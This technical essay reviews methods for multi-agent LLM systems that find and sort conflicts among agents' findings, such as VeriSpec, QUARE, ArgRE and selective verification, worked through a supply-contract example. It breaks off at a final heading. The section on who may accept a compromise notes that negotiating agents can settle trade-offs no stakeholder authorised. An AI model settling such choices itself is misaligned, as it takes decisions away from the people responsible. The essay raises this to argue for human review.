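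Similarity can't show whether two findings conflict, because a contradiction can resemble a statement as closely as a paraphrase does. *MOLDCAST* (Banerjee and Usbeck, 2026) tested this on pairs of Wikipedia sentences from before and after a factual edit. It paraphrased one sentence in each pair and checked which of the two originals scored higher against the paraphrase. Cosine similarity ranked the contradicting sentence above the agreeing one for 1.2% of 3,932 queries. The paper's own trained method raised this only to 39.9%. The method had learned to recognise which numbers a sentence mentions but not how large they are, so it treated 6 and 7 as no less contradictory than 6 and 90.

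The system can also choose pairs by assigning each finding a topic and comparing only findings on the same topic. This works well when conflicting findings share a topic, but related requirements often fall under different topics. *Enhancing User-Feedback Driven Requirements Prioritization* (2026) used a set of 50 requirements for a word processor, with 65 known dependencies between them. Only 29 of those dependencies were between requirements in the same cluster. Conflicts may not follow the same pattern as dependencies, but the system would still fail to compare the two log clauses if it filed clause 11 under data protection and clause 14 under audit. Allowing several topics per finding reduces this risk, provided the clauses share a topic such as "system logs".

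*COMPACT* (Singh, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) also records how clauses relate to one another. A model breaks each clause into eight fields, including who is bound, how strongly, to do what, to what object and by when. It groups the clauses by function, and a clause can belong to several groups. It then builds a clause graph with six types of link, in which one clause can define a term in another, complement it, make an exception to it, depend on it, conflict with it, or come before it in a sequence. In the supply contract, an exception link from clause 16.2 to clause 16.1 would point the judge directly to a possible explanation of the two notice periods.

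A human reviewer who checked the graphs of 10 contracts judged 91.4% of the links correct. That figure does not measure how many links were missing, and the instructions told the model to leave out any link without clear evidence. The model can record a conflict between two clauses in the same group, but when it links different groups, it cannot choose conflict as the type of link. If the log clauses share no group, the graph cannot show their conflict. Singh and colleagues built the graphs to generate 4,700 test scenarios about compliance and did not test them as a way of finding conflicts.

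Their scenario generator uses a rule that a builder could borrow. It pairs a permission with a prohibition when their subjects and objects are nearly the same, even if their actions differ. If the rule also covered duties, it would pair the log clauses, since both bind the supplier and concern logs, although one requires deletion and the other retention. The agents would again need a fixed list, this time of objects, so that they use the same name for "logs" and "records of monitoring activity".

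These methods miss different pairs, and most take little compute, so a sensible design compares every pair that at least one method selects. A pair is selected if its two statements have the same subject, the same party and object, or a high similarity score, or if one clause refers to the other. None of these studies tests that combination on agents' findings.

### Giving everything to one agent

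The simplest alternative is to give every finding to one agent without choosing pairs first. Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Epistemic Stability*, tried this on an incident report about a failed business system. Four agents worked in turn. One named the root cause, one ranked the affected components, one planned the repair and one wrote the final account. Since each agent saw the earlier outputs, a wrong diagnosis could make every later output wrong. A fifth agent, the Reconciler, then received the incident report and all four outputs, with instructions to look for contradictions, such as a repair that does not fit the root cause, and resolve them in one consistent report.

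A model then compared each result with a report that a single agent had written. It chose the four agents' report in 80 of 100 runs without the Reconciler, and in 10 of 10 runs with it. Ten runs are too few to establish an improvement, because a true rate of 80% would still produce ten wins out of ten about 11% of the time (0.8^10 ≈ 0.107). Every run used the same incident, and the model that judged the reports had also written them. Freeman and colleagues also did not count how many contradictions the Reconciler found or missed, so the result does not show how well it detects them.

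Another experiment in the same paper shows a risk of using similarity to measure agreement. A model generated project plans repeatedly until two consecutive plans had a similarity score of at least 0.85. Some pairs met this threshold even though one plan contained tasks that the other lacked.

One agent can reasonably keep in mind the six pairs that four outputs make, but three hundred findings make 44,850 pairs, and a single prompt doesn't ensure that the agent works through them all. The lead agents in the due-diligence study struggled with far fewer pairs when the two figures in a pair came from different agents.

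The Reconciler's instructions would also cause problems in a contract review because they require a single authoritative version. An agent that followed them would pick either 30 or 45 days for payment, and the lawyer would never see the conflict. A reconciling agent should instead list the conflicts, with both passages for each, and leave resolving them to a later step.

### Judging a pair: the VeriSpec method

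Xie and colleagues built VeriSpec to find rules in the Model Spec that require incompatible behaviour. It checks a document rather than agents' findings, but each rule resembles a finding with its source attached, and the same test can work for both.

VeriSpec writes each rule as four parts, (t, A, P, Q):

- t is a label that points to the source passage.
- A is the authority level. The Model Spec ranks its sections, and a rule from a higher level prevails over one from a lower level.
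- P is the precondition, the situation in which the rule applies.
- Q is the postcondition, what the assistant must do in that situation.

P and Q stay in ordinary English. Each rule also includes as context the definitions, examples and exceptions elsewhere in the document that affect its meaning.

For instance, one rule requires the assistant to change only what the user asked it to change when transforming a text. Another requires code that the assistant produces to have no syntax errors if someone will run it. The two rules are in different sections and seem largely unrelated.

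VeriSpec first ignored pairs of rules at different authority levels, since the ranking already settles which rule prevails. This reduced the 81,810 pairs to 27,589. Models then sorted the rules into 45 topics, with 162 rules in more than one. Grouping the rules by topic and level gave 113 groups, many with only one or two rules. VeriSpec merged the small groups with others at the same level that shared rules with them or had other ties, such as a cross-reference or a common example. This left 32 units of 5 to 26 rules. The median unit size was 16 rules, which makes 120 pairs. At that size, 32 units would contain 3,840 pairs, less than 5% of the original number. Claude Opus 5 read each unit five times, for a total of 160 requests.

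The judging rests on a definition. Two rules i and j, with combined context C, are inconsistent if

∃s: A_i = A_j ∧ P_i(s, C) ∧ P_j(s, C) ∧ UNSAT(Q_i(s, C), Q_j(s, C))

In words, the two rules have the same authority, and in at least one possible situation s, both apply and no behaviour satisfies both (UNSAT, short for "unsatisfiable"). Because the preconditions and postconditions all depend on C, an exception elsewhere in the document can stop a rule from applying or change what it requires.

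The model may report a pair only if it supplies the evidence that the definition requires. It must describe a concrete situation, called a witness, explain why both rules apply there, argue that no response could satisfy both, and show that the context does not resolve the conflict.

For the two rules above, the witness is a case where a user submits broken code, asks for explanatory comments, and wants only the code back. The assistant must either repair the code, which the user did not ask for, or return code that will not run. It can't mention the error in a separate note either, because the guidance on transformations doesn't allow one when the user wants only the output.

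Xie and colleagues compared VeriSpec with five simpler methods. All six used the same model and five attempts, and two human reviewers checked every report.

| Method | Reports | Valid | Share valid | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent given the whole document | 9 | 0 | 0% | $27.66 |
| One prompt with the whole document | 16 | 0 | 0% | $4.92 |
| Text of each section, evidence required | 10 | 1 | 10% | $58.64 |
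| Rules grouped by section, evidence required | 8 | 1 | 12.5% | $63.94 |
| Rules grouped by topic, no evidence required | 221 | 3 | 1.4% | $47.46 |
| VeriSpec: grouped by topic, evidence required | 13 | 5 | 38.5% | $55.62 |

The last two rows differ only in the demand for evidence. The reviewers read 221 reports and found 3 valid ones without that demand, compared with 5 valid ones out of 13 with it. Most of the invalid reports described a conflict that the document resolves through an exception, a worked example, the ranking of authority or a response that satisfies both rules. The rise from 3 to 5 valid reports could be chance, but the fall from 221 to 13 total reports is too large to be chance.

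Choosing pairs by topic also helped. The two methods that grouped text by section each found only one valid case, in which both rules were in the same section. They missed the conflict over broken code because its rules are far apart. Dividing a contract among agents by page could also miss conflicts between clauses that are far apart.

These figures don't give a reliable estimate of recall, the share of all real conflicts that a method finds, because nobody knows how many inconsistencies the Model Spec contains. Five is only a lower limit. VeriSpec's running total of reports reached 13 on the fifth and last attempt, so a sixth might have added more. Every attempt could also have missed conflicts among rules that never shared a unit.

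The "evidence" is an argument written by a model, and the reviewers rejected 8 of the 13 reports despite it. One of the five they accepted is debatable. In it, a parent describes conduct that endangers their child and asks to hear that they are not a bad parent. One rule allows the assistant to follow norms of politeness, and the other forbids flattery. An assistant that declines to reassure the parent breaks neither rule, because not using a permission does not violate it. The pair is therefore consistent on a strict reading of the definition. OpenAI's developers responded positively to all five reports and began internal discussions, which is encouraging but does not settle whether these two rules conflict.

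*CLASH* gives separate evidence that context prevents false alarms, and it can estimate recall because the researchers planted the contradictions. When GPT-5.1 saw only the two clauses in each candidate pair from the local government policies, it found 81 of the 100 planted contradictions and raised 29 false alarms. With five clauses of surrounding text on each side, it found 76 and raised 5 false alarms. Many of the harmless pairs were a general rule and its exception, and the extra text made that relationship clear. The count of false alarms leaves out flags that matched a planted clause with the wrong partner, so the true number may be higher.

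In the local government results, the models found 82% to 94% of the contradictions within one policy but only 55% to 59% of those between two. The researchers had rewritten the planted clauses in the vocabulary of the second policy, so these pairs were like the log clauses. When GPT-5.1 wrongly rejected a contradiction, it had usually decided that the two clauses governed different situations, a mistake that a strict judge will sometimes make.

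Asking a model to read a whole policy and list its internal contradictions also did poorly here, though in a different way from the Model Spec test. The model found more than 90% of the planted contradictions, but fewer than 14% of its reports were correct. Planted contradictions are probably easier to find than natural ones. When As Sami and colleagues applied their method to 27 volumes of US defence personnel policy with no planted contradictions, people confirmed two of the 30 candidates they checked.

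### The test applied to the supply contract

The log clauses in row (c) meet VeriSpec's definition. Both are in the main body, so neither outranks the other. Any log that the system writes on 1 March is a witness, because clauses 11 and 14 both apply to it. Clause 11 requires the supplier to delete the log within about 31 days, and clause 14 requires the supplier to keep it for at least 365 days, so the supplier cannot satisfy both. The pair would not be a conflict if other text allowed the supplier to comply with both clauses, for example if clause 11 covered only personal data and the auditors would accept logs with the names removed.

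The termination clauses in row (d) fail the test. The agents reported that the supplier must give 60 days' notice and also that it must give 30. The full text of clause 16.2 permits 30 days' notice rather than requiring it, and only if the customer has not paid. If the customer has paid, clause 16.2 does not apply, so there is no witness. There is no witness if the customer has not paid either, because the supplier can comply with both clauses by giving 60 days' notice, or give 30 and rely on the exception. To write down a witness, an agent would have to specify whether the customer has paid, which should lead it to the missing condition.

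The payment pair in row (a) also fails the test, since paying on day 20 satisfies both terms, but it is still a source contradiction. VeriSpec's definition covers only duties that nobody can fulfil together, so a system for contracts also needs to test whether two passages give different values for the same fact, with the same scope and conditions. It can do this by comparing the fields of the two records.

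VeriSpec's rule about authority would exclude the liability pair in row (b) from the test, because the amendment outranks clause 9. That rule makes sense when searching for defects in the document, since the ranking resolves the difference. But a lead agent must also check whether an agent has misread the contract, and it can only spot the finding that still gives the old cap of 100% by comparing it with the finding from the amendment. A system that compares findings should therefore keep pairs from different levels of authority.

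### What programs and formal solvers add

Once someone has written the log clauses as d ≤ 31 and d ≥ 365, a program can show that they are incompatible without a language model, and it will give the same answer every time. For amounts, deadlines and notice periods, this comparison should come before any model's judgment, and a model or a person should check that the inequalities match the text.

Formal solvers extend this to rules with triggers and exceptions. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu, 2025) presents SLEEC-LLM, a tool for people who write social, legal and ethical rules for machines. They write the rules in a small formal language built from "when", "then", "unless" and "within". One rule requires a care robot to call emergency support within two minutes when the user has fallen. Another forbids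 the call during those two minutes if the emergency level is low. An existing program translates the rules into mathematical notation, and a model checker explores the sequences of events they allow. If the checker reaches a point where the robot cannot obey every rule, it returns the sequence that led there.

That sequence is a witness in VeriSpec's sense, but a lawyer would struggle to read it. In the robot example, it is a list of event names followed by clock ticks. SLEEC-LLM gives a language model this list, the rules and a description of the robot, and the model explains the scenario in plain words and suggests two repairs. The language model does not help find the conflict.

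Two small groups of experts in law, ethics and psychology tried to repair sets of four faulty rules within 25 minutes. With the model's explanations, both groups repaired all four, one in 12 and a half minutes and the other in 25. Without them, each group repaired only two. Both groups had the explanations in the first round and worked on a different machine's rules in the second, where practice should have helped them but tiredness could have hurt them. Some participants had trouble with syntax errors in the suggested rules. This is weak evidence because there were only two groups. It concerns understanding and repairing conflicts rather than finding them, since the model checker found them in both rounds.

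For the supply contract, a solver is useful mainly because it searches systematically for situations where the terms conflict. A language model has to generate the example of a fault at midnight to detect that the four-hour limit for attending faults clashes with the ban on night visits, but a model checker will reach that case as long as the formal rules include the time of day.

But the guarantee covers only the formal rules, and someone has to translate the contract into them. Xie and colleagues kept the Model Spec in English because formal languages tend to flatten the differences between "may", "should" and "must", and to lose defaults, exceptions and softer obligations. A model can make these errors when it translates, while manual translation takes experts a lot of time. For example, a contractual duty to respond "within a reasonable time" doesn't specify a number of hours. If the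 translator enters four hours, the solver may report a conflict that the parties never agreed to, and if the translator drops the phrase, the solver may miss a real one. The condition "if the customer has not paid" in clause 16.2 is as easy to lose in translation as in an agent's summary, and without it the solver would report a definite conflict between the termination clauses.

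## Sorting flagged conflicts by what caused them

Once the system has judged that two findings seem incompatible, it can sort the pair by cause, asking these questions in order and stopping at the first "yes":

1. Is there reason to doubt that a finding matches the text now in force? Warning signs include a quotation that does not occur at the stated location, and a list of pages read that leaves out an amendment. The pair is a probable misreading and goes to a recheck.
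2. Does another passage reconcile the two findings, such as an exception, a definition or an order of precedence? The pair is an apparent conflict, and the system closes it and cites that passage.
3. Do the two passages give different answers to one question of fact? The pair is a source contradiction, and the system reports both passages to a person.
4. Is there a situation in which both demands apply and nobody could meet both? The pair holds incompatible requirements, and someone with authority has to decide which demand takes priority.

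If every answer is "no", the findings are compatible and the system keeps both. The question about misreadings comes first because the other questions assume accurate findings. Question 2 comes before questions 3 and 4 because an exception or a precedence clause can remove either kind of conflict.

The four pairs from the supply contract stop at different questions:

| Pair | Where the questions stop | What the system does |
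|---|---|---|
| (a) Payment, 30 or 45 days | Question 3: both quotations are accurate, nothing ranks the main body against the schedules, and the periods differ for the same invoices | Reports clause 7.2 and Schedule B to a person |
| (b) Liability cap, 100% or 150% | Question 1: the agent that reported 100% had not read Amendment 1 | Orders a recheck of clause 9 with the amendment |
| (c) Logs, delete or keep | Question 4: the supplier must delete a log after 30 days and still have it 11 months later | Asks the parties which duty should give way |
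| (d) Termination, 60 or 30 days | Question 2: clause 16.2 allows 30 days if the customer has not paid | Joins the findings and closes the pair, citing clause 16.2 |

In the termination pair, one agent left out a condition, an omission that could be mistaken for a misreading. Adding "if the customer has not paid" makes the 30-day finding correct, whereas no added condition would make 100% the current cap. If the agent's quotation already contains the missing words, the lead agent can restore them without a recheck.

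If the contract had a clause 2 that put the main body above the schedules, the payment pair would stop at question 2, and the system would close it at 30 days, citing clause 2. A note to the customer would still be useful, because its accounts staff may be working from Schedule B. If clause 2 instead let the schedules prevail "on prices", a lawyer would have to decide whether a payment period is a matter of price. Neither version would help with the log clauses, because both are in the main body.

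Answering "no" to question 2 is difficult because it is a claim about the whole contract. Sami and colleagues found that a model that received the clauses around each passage judged pairs better than one that had tools to search for context. But a precedence clause may be twenty pages from either passage, so the sorting agent, like the specialist agents, also needs the passages that govern the whole contract. If nobody has looked for such a clause, it is too early to call the pair a source contradiction.

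For question 3, *Beyond Correctness* (2026) has a useful checklist, although it is meant to catch a model contradicting itself within one answer. The two statements must concern the same object, under the same conditions, at the same time, and measured in the same way. It must be impossible for both to be true, and both must still be in effect. The old liability cap fails the last test because the amendment replaced it.

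### How well models name the cause

The closest evidence comes from web search, where retrieved pages often disagree. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025) sorts search results into five categories: the pages agree, they give different answers that can all be right, they take sides on a contested topic, some are out of date, or some are wrong. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in that earlier work, telling a model the correct category improved its responses by about 24 percentage points. Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues then used 406 queries to test how well models identify the category themselves. Eleven small "decision models", which return probabilities for fixed options instead of writing text, chose the right category 50% to 67% of the time. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a general language model, did so 70% of the time.

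Khatri and colleagues also tried replacing the single choice with a series of yes/no questions, much like the list above. Accuracy fell for all 11 decision models. One model tended to answer "yes" when asked whether differing answers could all be correct, even on contested topics, so it put 89 of 102 contested topics in the wrong category. Reordering the questions fixed this for that model, but the new order was not more accurate than the single choice for any of the 11 models and was less accurate for four.

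A builder should therefore be careful about splitting the four questions into separate model calls, since an early mistake can determine the result. An alternative is to give the model all the definitions in one call and ask for a single label and the passage that supports it. Contract clauses differ from web pages, so both designs need testing on real pairs. Confidence scores may also help. When Khatri and colleagues sent the quarter of queries on which a decision model had the lowest confidence to Gemini 3.8 Flash, the accuracy of 8 of the 11 combinations was statistically indistinguishable from Gemini's alone, at 25% to 37% of the cost.

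The wording of the task also affects whether a model reports a conflict. *Solving versus Verifying* (2026) tested six models on tax cases with contradictory facts. The strongest models reported the conflict when asked to verify the input, but when asked to calculate the tax, they gave the answer they would have given without the contradiction and didn't warn about it. An agent that sorts the payment pair should therefore say whether clause 7.2 and Schedule B conflict before anyone asks it how long the customer has to pay.

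### Negotiating over incompatible requirements

When a pair stops at question 4, someone has to choose between two demands. In QUARE, the five-agent requirements system from the opening section, the agents negotiate that choice. Each agent first writes requirements for its own concern, working from a project description of 58 to 323 words.

A coordinator compares the requirements by text similarity and passes every pair above 0.85 to a language model, which gives it one of three labels:

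- Redundant: the two requirements ask for much the same thing.
- Resource-bound: they compete for something limited, such as time or energy.
- Logically incompatible: they demand states of the system that exclude each other.

The log clauses would be logically incompatible. The last two labels can be hard to tell apart, though. Cheng and colleagues give the conflict between encryption time and response time as an example of logical incompatibility, although both requirements compete for the same milliseconds.

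Pairs with either conflict label go to negotiation. In each round one agent proposes a requirement, the others criticise it from the standpoint of their own concerns, and a moderator writes a synthesis. In symbols,

r_{k+1} = G(r_k, critique(A_j, r_k))

where r_k is the requirement at round k, A_j is an agent that criticises it, and G is the step that writes the next version. The loop ends when two successive versions are nearly identical or after three rounds. The aim is the requirement r* that best serves all the agents together:

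r* = argmax_r Σ w_i · Q_i(r)

Q_i(r) is how well requirement r serves agent i's concern, and w_i is the priority weight of that concern. With five agents, each weight is 1/5 unless the project sets different weights. The negotiation only approximates this aim, because a language model writes each version without searching through all possible versions. If a conflict remains after three rounds, a later merging step applies the weights.

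The main example is a self-driving car's perception system, which must combine data from several sensors. The safety agent set a limit of 500 milliseconds for this step, to allow verification through two channels, while the efficiency agent set a limit of 30 milliseconds. The two statements had a similarity of 0.91, and the model labelled the conflict resource-bound.

In round 1, the efficiency agent objected that 500 ms is five times the car's planning cycle. In round 2, the safety agent proposed a fast path of at most 30 ms for 95% of cases and a thorough path of at most 500 ms for anomalies. The efficiency agent asked for the fast path to cover at least 99% of cases, the thorough path to run without holding up planning, and a fallback to keep planning going in the meantime. The safety agent accepted all three conditions in round 3.

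This is better than splitting the difference at, say, 100 ms, which would have been too slow for planning and perhaps too fast for full verification. But both original requirements are upper limits, so a system that finishes in 30 ms satisfies them, and they would not count as a conflict under VeriSpec's test. They conflict only if verification through two channels needs more than 30 ms, and neither requirement includes that claim. Faster hardware might remove the conflict. Before anyone negotiates, the system should state the assumption that makes two demands incompatible, so that an engineer can check it.

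### Comparing resolution rates

Cheng and colleagues compared QUARE with two earlier systems on five small projects. *MARE* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2024) divides the work by task among five agents. One of them checks the draft, and its error report can trigger a revision. *iReDev* (Jin, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses six agents with expert knowledge in their prompts and pauses at important handoffs so that people can confirm or correct the result.

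QUARE resolved 25.0% of the conflicts it detected, compared with 66.7% for MARE and 46.7% for iReDev. It also detected 3.2 times as many conflicts as MARE. The resolution rate is

resolution rate = conflicts resolved / conflicts detected

so each system's own detector sets the denominator. For every 100 conflicts that MARE detected, the figures work out roughly as follows:

| | MARE | QUARE |
|---|---|---|
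| Detected | 100 | 320 |
| Resolved | 67 | 80 |
| Left open | 33 | 240 |

QUARE resolved about 1.2 times as many conflicts as MARE and left about seven times as many open. It might have done exactly as well as MARE on the conflicts that both systems found. If it resolved 67 of those 100 and only 13 of the other 220, its overall rate would still be 25%. A system could also reach 100% by detecting only one easy conflict and resolving it.

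Cheng and colleagues attribute the low rate to more thorough detection. That is plausible, but they report no human check of whether the extra conflicts were real. None of QUARE's three labels fits two requirements that are similar, compatible and not redundant, such as time limits for two different sensors, so the model may have called some of those pairs conflicts. The resolution rate is the same whether most of the extra 220 conflicts are real and give a person a fuller picture of the trade-offs, or are false alarms that waste that person's time.

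The rates for MARE and iReDev are also uncertain because neither system had public code. Cheng and colleagues rebuilt both from the published descriptions, and the original papers report no resolution rates for comparison. In the rebuilt iReDev, language models replaced the people who would normally confirm each result. *ArgRE* (Cheng, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by much of the same team, even lists the conflict resolution of MARE and iReDev as "None". The 66.7% and 46.7% therefore describe the rebuilt systems and show little about how iReDev performs with people in it.

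Much of the other scoring relied on language models. A model judge rated the feasibility of QUARE's requirements at 4.97 out of 5, against 3.73 for each of the other systems. Two people scored a sample of 74 requirements without knowing which system had produced them, and gave QUARE 4.30 and the others 4.27. QUARE also led on verifiability (whether someone could test that the requirement is met), by a full point with the model judge but only about a quarter of a point with the human raters. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the model judge favoured explicit numbers and references to standards.

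Two further results look stronger than they are. The requirements kept 100% of their meaning during negotiation, as measured by text similarity, but QUARE only records conflicts and proposed resolutions in that phase, so the text of the requirements could not have changed. All three systems also got a perfect score for logical consistency, even though MARE had left a third of its detected conflicts unresolved. Either later steps removed all of those conflicts or the consistency check can't detect them.

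The 0.85 threshold came from trials on the self-driving system alone, where thresholds below 0.80 produced too many false positives and those above 0.90 missed real conflicts. The team also refined its prompts on that system, then used the same threshold and prompts for the other four, which include a cash machine and a library. The best threshold for those systems, or for a contract, could be quite different. Every run used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, and the study reports no significance tests. It shows that agents can turn some conflicts into workable proposals, but it doesn't establish how often the proposals are good.

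### Who may accept a compromise

Agents may agree on a compromise that no stakeholder authorised. In the *ArgRE* version of the self-driving example, the project description requires a 30 ms planning budget, compliance with a safety standard and low energy use. The agents themselves supplied the other figures they negotiated over (500 ms, 95% and 99%). Under the final design, the car keeps planning with the fast path's data while the thorough check runs. At 100 km/h, it travels about 14 metres in 500 ms. An engineer responsible for the car's safety should decide whether that risk is acceptable.

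The priority weights raise the same problem less visibly. Equal weights are not neutral, because they treat safety and energy use as equally important. A weight also cannot make a choice lawful. If data-protection law required the supplier to delete its logs after 30 days, the supplier could not lawfully keep them, however high the weight on auditing.

*ArgRE* shows how much can depend on this setting. The system records each objection as an attack on a proposal. It accepts a proposal if nothing attacks it, or if accepted arguments defeat every attack. In the self-driving project, a proposal for fast processing and one for a power limit attacked each other. Under a cautious rule, the system accepted neither and flagged the gap for a person. Under a priority-based rule, it kept the fast processing and deferred the power limit, because efficiency ranked above sustainability. But Cheng and colleagues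 list equal weights of 0.175 for those two concerns in this project, so it is unclear who chose the ranking.

Across the five projects, the priority-based rule also scored higher on compliance with standards (86.2% compared with 78.3%), so a team that chose its settings by that score would choose the rule that keeps the person out of the decision.

Cheng and colleagues reply that QUARE absorbs nothing silently. It keeps a trace of the proposals, objections and trade-offs, which a person can review. This is an advantage over a system that merges two demands and discards the originals, since a reviewer can see that a 500 ms limit once existed and why it changed. But the reply holds only if the trace is complete and someone reads it. In *ArgRE*, which the team built partly to improve traceability, the full chain from first proposal to accepted requirement could be reconstructed for 40.9% of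 accepted requirements on average. In the self-driving project, which had the most serious safety conflicts, the figure was 19.0%.

Three raters found decisions better justified with the *ArgRE* traces than without them (4.32 versus 3.07 out of 5), though they agreed with one another only weakly. The version without traces was only a list of final requirements, so the comparison mostly shows that some explanation is better than none. No one has yet tested whether a trace helps a reviewer catch a bad compromise.

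Asking the user before making a change is safer than recording it afterwards. *Requirements analysis*, a feature of the coding tool Kiro, turns each problem it finds in a specification into a question with two options, and updates the requirement after the user answers. The user can also let a model pick the answer, but this removes the safeguard.

The best answer for the log clauses could be a third option. Negotiating agents might propose that the supplier delete personal data after 30 days and keep the rest of each log for 12 months, a split much like the one between the fast and thorough paths. The system should present this to the parties' lawyers as a suggestion, along with the full text of clauses 11 and 14, an example of a log that falls under both, and the assumption that auditors can work without the personal data. Both clauses remain in force and the item stays open until the parties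 agree to an amendment.

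## Choosing what to recheck and what to send to a person

A long contract can yield hundreds of findings, too many to check twice. The system needs a rule for choosing which to recheck and which to send to a lawyer. Findings on which agents disagree are good candidates, but checking only those will miss every item that all the agents got wrong in the same way.

### Close votes and unanimous votes

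Suppose nine agents each answer yes or no to whether the supply contract caps liability at 100% of annual fees. The vote margin is the difference between the numbers of agents on the two sides, so a 5–4 vote has a margin of 1 and a unanimous vote has a margin of 9. A unanimous vote can be wrong even though it looks less doubtful than a 5–4 vote. If someone left Amendment 1 out of the file that all nine agents received, they will probably all wrongly answer yes. This is a shared failure, in which several agents err because they rely on the same flawed evidence or share a weakness.

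Krishnamaneni and Kurni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, worked out when each kind of vote is worth checking. Their model has nine workers who vote and a verifier whose answer can replace the majority's. In the 90% of cases with ordinary conditions, each worker errs 20% of the time, independently of the others. In the other 10%, a shared failure raises each worker's error rate to 80% or, in a more severe version, to 90%. The verifier errs 2% of the time in either condition. They calculated the results exactly over all 512 possible patterns of votes, without running a language model, so the figures follow from the assumed error rates and do not measure deployed agents.

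The gain from one check at margin m is

gain(m) = e(m) − v(m)

where e(m) is the majority's error rate at that margin and v(m) is the verifier's.

In a unanimous vote, the workers are either all right or all wrong. They are all right almost only in ordinary conditions, with probability 0.9 × 0.8⁹ ≈ 0.12080. They are all wrong almost only in a shared failure. If workers then err 80% of the time, the probability is 0.1 × 0.8⁹ ≈ 0.01342, and the error rate of a unanimous vote is

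e(9) = 0.01342 / (0.01342 + 0.12080) ≈ 10.00%

If they err 90% of the time, the probability of a unanimous wrong answer rises to 0.1 × 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.03874, and the error rate becomes

e(9) = 0.03874 / (0.03874 + 0.12080) ≈ 24.28%

Without shared failures, a unanimous vote would be wrong about once in 262,000 cases.

The same calculation for every margin gives the following table. The gain from a check is the error rate minus the verifier's 2%.

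| Vote | Share of cases (80% error in a shared failure) | Majority wrong (80%) | Share of cases (90% error in a shared failure) | Majority wrong (90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–4 | 8.3% | 26.0% | 7.5% | 20.8% |
| 6–3 | 17.9% | 11.2% | 16.5% | 4.2% |
| 7–2 | 30.2% | 10.1% | 28.9% | 6.0% |
| 8–1 | 30.2% | 10.0% | 31.1% | 12.5% |
| 9–0 | 13.4% | 10.0% | 16.0% | 24.3% |

When workers err 80% of the time in a shared failure, close votes are the best cases to recheck. Checking every 5–4 and 6–3 vote covers 26.15% of cases and lowers the final error rate from 11.57% to 7.93%. Checking the same number of randomly chosen cases lowers it only to 9.06%.

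At 90% the order reverses, and checking the 5–4 and 6–3 votes leaves an error rate of 9.98%, compared with 9.41% for random checks. The 5–4 votes are still worth checking, but more than two thirds of the checks go to 6–3 votes, which are wrong only 4.2% of the time. Such a severe shared failure usually misleads eight or nine of the workers, so it seldom produces a 6–3 split. The best policy is to check unanimous votes first, then 5–4 votes, and use any remaining checks on 8–1 votes, which lowers the error rate to 6.73%.

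The choice between these policies depends on whether a shared failure misleads 80% or 90% of the agents, which a builder will rarely know. It also depends on the verifier, which will make the same mistake if it reads the same file without Amendment 1. In the 80% version of the model, a verifier that is always wrong during shared failures leaves an error rate of 11.80% if it checks every case, slightly worse than no checking. In the 90% version, a verifier that is wrong in half of the shared failures gains only 10.6 percentage points on a unanimous vote, compared with 18.2 on a 5–4 vote. Checking unanimous answers is therefore worthwhile mainly when the checker has evidence that the agents lacked, such as the signed documents from the client.

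The lead agent also needs the vote counts, both to see the margin and to find the overall majority. Suppose nine workers report in groups of three through intermediate agents that pass on only their group's majority. The final verdict then differs from the majority of all nine workers in 54 of the 512 possible yes/no vote patterns. For example, if two workers vote yes in each of two groups and none do in the third, the verdict is yes with only four of nine votes. The system should record the votes before the agents see one another's answers, since debate can lead them to agree while the error remains.

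Findings from only one agent have no vote margin. The system should count these unopposed findings separately from findings on which several agents agree.

### How often agreement hides an error

Measurements show that different models' errors are far from independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers on 1,000 pairs of short texts. Each model judged whether the second text follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither, which is close to judging whether two findings conflict. The answer that most of 100 human annotators had chosen counted as correct.

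Kohli measured how much information the panel provides with a formula from survey statistics:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ̄)

Here k is the number of judges and φ̄ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With an average correlation of 0.391, the nine judges give 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18 effective votes. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise the total above about 2.6.

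All nine judges agreed on 319 of the pairs, and their shared answer was wrong in 9.1% of them. If the judges' errors had been independent, that rate would have been about 0.02%. On the 681 pairs where at least one judge disagreed, the majority was wrong 36.9% of the time.

Using models from different developers helped little. The most strongly correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and when Kohli kept only the best judge from each developer, the number of effective votes fell to 1.93. Asking the judges to reason step by step also lowered the number, to 1.94. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that even 32 judges provide only 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes on tasks of this kind. It also found that, in panels of five or seven, replacing one or two of the strongest judges with weaker ones that made different mistakes could raise both accuracy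 and the diversity of errors.

These figures may overstate the problem for contracts. The texts come from a collection known for human disagreement, so some of the "errors" are defensible readings. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of annotators agreed, Kohli's nine judges still provided only 2.67 effective votes. The judges also include models as old as GPT-4o, and newer ones may behave differently.

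Kohli's counts give a rough idea of how to divide a fixed number of checks between disputed and unanimous pairs. The panel made about 280 errors, about 251 on disputed pairs and 29 on unanimous ones. Suppose a perfect checker can examine 200 pairs. If it picks all of them from the disputed group, it will correct about 74 errors. If it moves 20 of the checks to unanimous pairs, it will correct about 68, or about six fewer.

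By checking a random sample of unanimous answers, the builder learns how often they are wrong, which checking disputed items cannot reveal. This rate distinguishes the version of the voting model in which close votes should be rechecked first from the version in which unanimous votes should be. In 60 such checks, the builder should expect about 6 errors if the true rate is 10% and about 15 if it is 24%. That difference is usually large enough to tell the two rates apart.

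This suggests using most of the checks on disputed findings, while always checking a random sample of the agreed findings and another of the unopposed ones. The builder can then move checks towards whichever group yields the most corrections per check. The samples must be random because picking findings that already look suspicious would exaggerate the group's error rate. Krishnamaneni and Kurni likewise recommend sampling across vote margins, and add that the builder should estimate the verifier's error rate too.

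An agent's confidence is a poor substitute for this sample. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested ways of choosing which answers to financial questions a person should review. When the person could review 20% of the answers, methods based on visible signs of uncertainty caught 7% to 25% of the confident wrong answers, while choosing at random would catch about 20%. Methods that read a model's internal activations caught 26% to 40%, but most users of commercial models can't access these activations.

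### What a check can change

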